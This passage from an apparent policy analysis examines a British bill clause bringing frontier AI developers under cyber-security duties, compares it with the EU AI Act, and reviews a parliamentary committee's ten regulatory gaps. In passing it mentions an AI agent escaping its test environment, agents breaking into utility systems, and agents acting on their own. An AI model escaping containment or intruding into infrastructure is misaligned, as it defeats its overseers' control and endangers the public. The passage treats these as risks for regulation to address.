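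An AI developer could be covered as a critical supplier to essential services. Smith's example is an energy company or data centre that uses a developer's model or builds on one with open weights. As introduced, the Bill lets a regulator designate a critical supplier only if the company supplies a regulated organisation directly and a failure could seriously disrupt the economy or daily life. A developer that sells a hospital group access to its model might well meet this test. It is less clear that Alibaba would meet it if a British water company downloaded its weights, since the two might never have dealt with each other.

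This link to essential services is the biggest difference from the AI Act, which covers models based on their capabilities. The clause might not cover a very capable model that no British essential service used, or one that its developer was still testing in California, even though the summer's incidents happened under those conditions.

The Bill also covers a narrower range of incidents, because it is about the security of networks and information systems. An agent that broke into a power company would clearly be relevant. If a chatbot helped someone design a pathogen, an inspector would struggle to call that a cyber incident, because no network would have been disrupted. The clause is therefore a weak basis for dealing with biological risk, though ministers could still learn something useful about such a model if they had it tested for other reasons.

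A duty to report near misses would be valuable because serious accidents are rare and near misses are more common. If an agent escapes from its test environment and an engineer stops it within minutes, nobody is harmed, but other laboratories could learn which control failed. The duty would have to define a near miss carefully, because frontier developers run huge numbers of tests that try to make a model misbehave. Reporting every test that succeeded would make important incidents hard to find. A duty that covered only companies would not have applied to AISI's own incident.

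The clause would apply to developers anywhere in the world. It would have little effect otherwise, since nearly all frontier developers are foreign. But a British inspector cannot enter an office in San Francisco without the company's consent or American help, so the government would have to rely on fines and on the company's wish to keep its British customers.

The Bill as introduced allows fines of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for the most serious breaches of its ordinary duties. If ministers applied that limit to AI developers, the percentage would be higher than the AI Act's 3%. The Bill also lets ministers give directions when national security is at risk, with fines of up to 10% of turnover for disobeying them. Ministers might be able to use this power to restrict a designated developer's service in an emergency, but an express power of recall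 would be a more certain basis for halting a model.

Telecompaper also reports that British authorities could share information abroad only with partners in the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), Switzerland and the Five Eyes alliance. This would help cooperation with the EU's AI Office, but the list omits Japan, South Korea and Singapore, which belong to the same network of testing institutes as Britain.

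Ministers would set much of the detail later, in secondary legislation (rules made under powers in an Act). The government has promised to consult industry first. Developers would therefore probably have no new duties on the day the Bill became law.

The Commons had already passed its version of the Bill, on 16 June, when ministers tabled the clause. Smith expected peers to debate the clause on 26 October, at the last stage where they normally make substantial changes. The Commons must then accept, alter or reject any Lords additions before the Bill can become an Act. The consultation and the regulations would delay the first duties on developers until 2027 at the earliest.

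| Point | British clause, as tabled in October 2026 | European Commission's powers over general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| What brings a developer in | A connection to essential services, for example as a critical supplier | Placing a general-purpose model on the EU market; the main safety duties apply to models with systemic risk |
| Information | Ministers could inspect AI companies | Can demand documents and other information |
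| Testing | Ministers could test platforms and require developers to test their models | Can evaluate a model itself; developers must already test for systemic risks |
| Incidents | AI-related cyber incidents; near misses under consideration | Serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health |
| Access before release | No known deadline for handing over a model | No express right |
| Stopping a model | No known power of recall | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU |
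| Sanctions | Yes; details depend on the final Act and regulations | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In use | Not before an Act, a consultation and regulations | Since 2 August 2026 |

The British clause could go further than EU law by letting a minister order particular tests. The AI Act requires developers to test their models but lets them choose many of the tests. Under the British clause, a minister might require a developer to test whether its model could take over a water company's control systems. AISI would be the obvious body to design such a test.

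### Ten gaps and five approaches

A month after the government tabled the clause, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth*, the report that praised AISI but objected to developers making the final decisions on risk. Five of the ten gaps it identifies concern the period before the public can use a model. Britain has not defined which harms and risks are acceptable. It has no legal right of access to models, no independent check on developers' safety claims, too few controls on training and internal use, and no requirement for evidence of safety before release.

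The other five gaps matter mostly once something has gone wrong or a model is in use. Developers do not have to report incidents, and ministers cannot restrict or halt a model. Safeguards are too weak for irreversible releases, such as publishing a model's weights. People who suffer harm lack adequate remedies, and whistleblowers lack protection.

The October clause could help address access, verification and incident reporting, at least for cyber risk. But in November it was not yet in use and depended on regulations that nobody had written, so the Committee still had to count all three as gaps. It also listed the lack of a power to halt a model.

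The Committee argues for a statutory right of access because developers can withhold cooperation under the voluntary system. A developer might refuse to supply a new model before release, fail to disclose an incident, or decline to act when AISI considers a model more dangerous than the developer does. A right of access would solve only the first problem. A reporting duty would deal with the second, and the third requires a power to restrict or halt the model. If Parliament granted only a right of access, AISI could examine a dangerous model before release but could not keep it off the market.

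To close the gaps, the Committee suggests that Britain may need five approaches together:

- specific laws and regulations against known risks
- a general legal duty on developers to prevent harm
- digital rights, with remedies for people whose rights a company breaches
- criminal penalties for people who misuse models to cause harm
- international cooperation, including a convention on AI safety

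The general duty is the most ambitious of the domestic proposals. It has a model in the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which requires employers to protect their workers so far as is "reasonably practicable" and leaves inspectors and courts to decide what that means in a particular factory. A similar duty on AI developers could cover a danger that Parliament had not foreseen, which a list of required tests could not. But many years of accidents had shown what reasonable care looked like in factories, while frontier developers have only a few years of experience and no agreed limit on risk. The duty would therefore be hard to enforce until the government has filled the first of the ten gaps.

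Criminal penalties are relatively easy to write, but they apply to the user, who may be abroad or anonymous, and they cannot punish an AI agent that acted on its own.

The Committee also makes an economic case. It cites estimates from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that AI could raise Britain's annual productivity growth by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points over the next decade. The Committee calculates that this could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. It argues that Britain will get these benefits only if people and companies trust AI, and that recent incidents have damaged that trust. The argument is reasonable, but the figures don't show how much of what AI might add to the economy would be lost without a safety law.

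Governments normally reply to a committee report within two months, so a reply is due by mid-January 2027. Jonathan Reynolds partly answered the report in a BBC interview on 6 December, when he rejected the idea of Britain legislating alone on frontier AI. This is hard to reconcile with the government's request to Parliament in October for power to make developers test their models. The two positions are compatible only if ministers see the clause as protection for essential services and not as a general law on frontier AI. This apparent conflict shows why the Committee wants the government to explain how its existing, proposed and new laws would fit together.

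### Objections to the clause

Smith accepts that AI risks are real and that the government has a role in reducing them, but she objects, among other things, to how ministers introduced the powers. She calls the Lords debate on 26 October probably the only real chance for either House to examine them. MPs would still have to consider the Lords' changes, but they usually spend only a few hours doing so and take no evidence. Microsoft, Cloudflare, National Grid and PauseAI's British branch sent written evidence when a Commons committee examined the Bill in February, but they could not comment on the new clause because it did not exist until eight months later.

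The promised consultation would give companies a chance to influence the regulations. It is a poor substitute for parliamentary scrutiny of the powers themselves, because Parliament would have granted those powers before the consultation began, and members can accept or reject most regulations but cannot amend them.

Ministers' wide discretion is a related concern, and peers had made similar complaints about this Bill before anyone added AI to it. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) includes an amendment from Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, against a power that would let ministers change how Parliament scrutinises a code of practice. It followed a recommendation from the Lords committee that checks such powers. A minister with loosely defined authority over AI companies could use it against a company that had annoyed the government,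 or could make no regulations at all.

Giving ministers some discretion makes sense because a list of required tests written in 2024 would have missed much of what agents did in the summer of 2026. Parliament could still set the main limits in the Act: which developers are covered, what evidence ministers need before ordering a test, how developers can appeal, and how officials must protect confidential information about a model. Ministers could then update the technical details by regulation.

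Smith's remaining objection is that developers might withhold their models from Britain, which depends on American and Chinese technology. She cites GovAI's study of late releases as evidence that regulation is already delaying access. But those delays came mainly from data protection law and had disappeared by early 2026, so the study is weak evidence of how companies would react to a testing power.

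The government has good reason to worry about Britain's dependence on frontier AI developers. In two pilot programmes, officials used frontier AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the software of 18 departments, and on 12 October ministers announced an urgent extension of this work. If a developer withdrew its best model over a British inspection, the loss could slow repairs to the systems that the Cyber Bill is meant to protect. Ministers could reduce this risk by asking for tests that developers already run or that AISI can finish before the planned launch. Demands for source code, weights or long delays would be more likely to drive companies away.

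### The choices for a British law

Parliament could go beyond the October clause by passing a separate law for frontier developers. A narrow version would resemble the testing bill that Labour shelved. It would help most with companies such as Meta and xAI, which have no confirmed pre-release test with AISI. It would also let Parliament set terms that the voluntary agreements lack, such as a minimum testing period and access to a version of the model without safeguards. A law that also allowed a regulator to delay a release would give Britain much more leverage, but it would be the version most likely to make a developer launch late in Britain or avoid the country.

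The campaign group ControlAI wants far more. Its draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligent AI in the United Kingdom. Google DeepMind would be the frontier developer most affected, while its rivals in California could carry on unless other countries passed similar laws.

Aligning with the EU would burden developers less, because those that sell in Europe already have to comply with the AI Act. Britain could require the same evaluations and incident reports and accept the documents that companies prepare for the AI Office. British officials would then receive information that they currently have no right to see, and a British regulator would find it easier to exchange confidential information with the Commission. A developer that disliked the rules would gain little by leaving Britain if it still sold in the EU.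 However, copying the Act would not give AISI a right to test models before release, because the Act does not expressly give the AI Office that right. Britain would also have to follow rules it has no vote on, unless it kept the freedom to depart from later changes.

The third choice is to keep testing voluntary and add a statutory backstop. AISI would continue to agree access with developers, and a separate authority could compel access only if a company refused, missed a deadline or ignored a serious finding. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI might notice little change most of the time. But AISI would no longer have to accept whatever a developer offered, since both sides would know that the authority could step in if they failed to agree. The threat would have to be credible, because a developer that knew ministers feared losing access to models could refuse and expect them to back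 down.

The October clause is closest to this third choice, and ministers could build on it. To make it a backstop for frontier AI in general, Parliament would have to extend it to capable models that no essential service uses, cover dangers other than cyber-attack, set a deadline for access before release, and allow a regulator to halt a model. Such a backstop would probably give the most leverage for the least disruption to AISI's work. None of the three choices would protect Britain against an American order that forbade a company to share its model.
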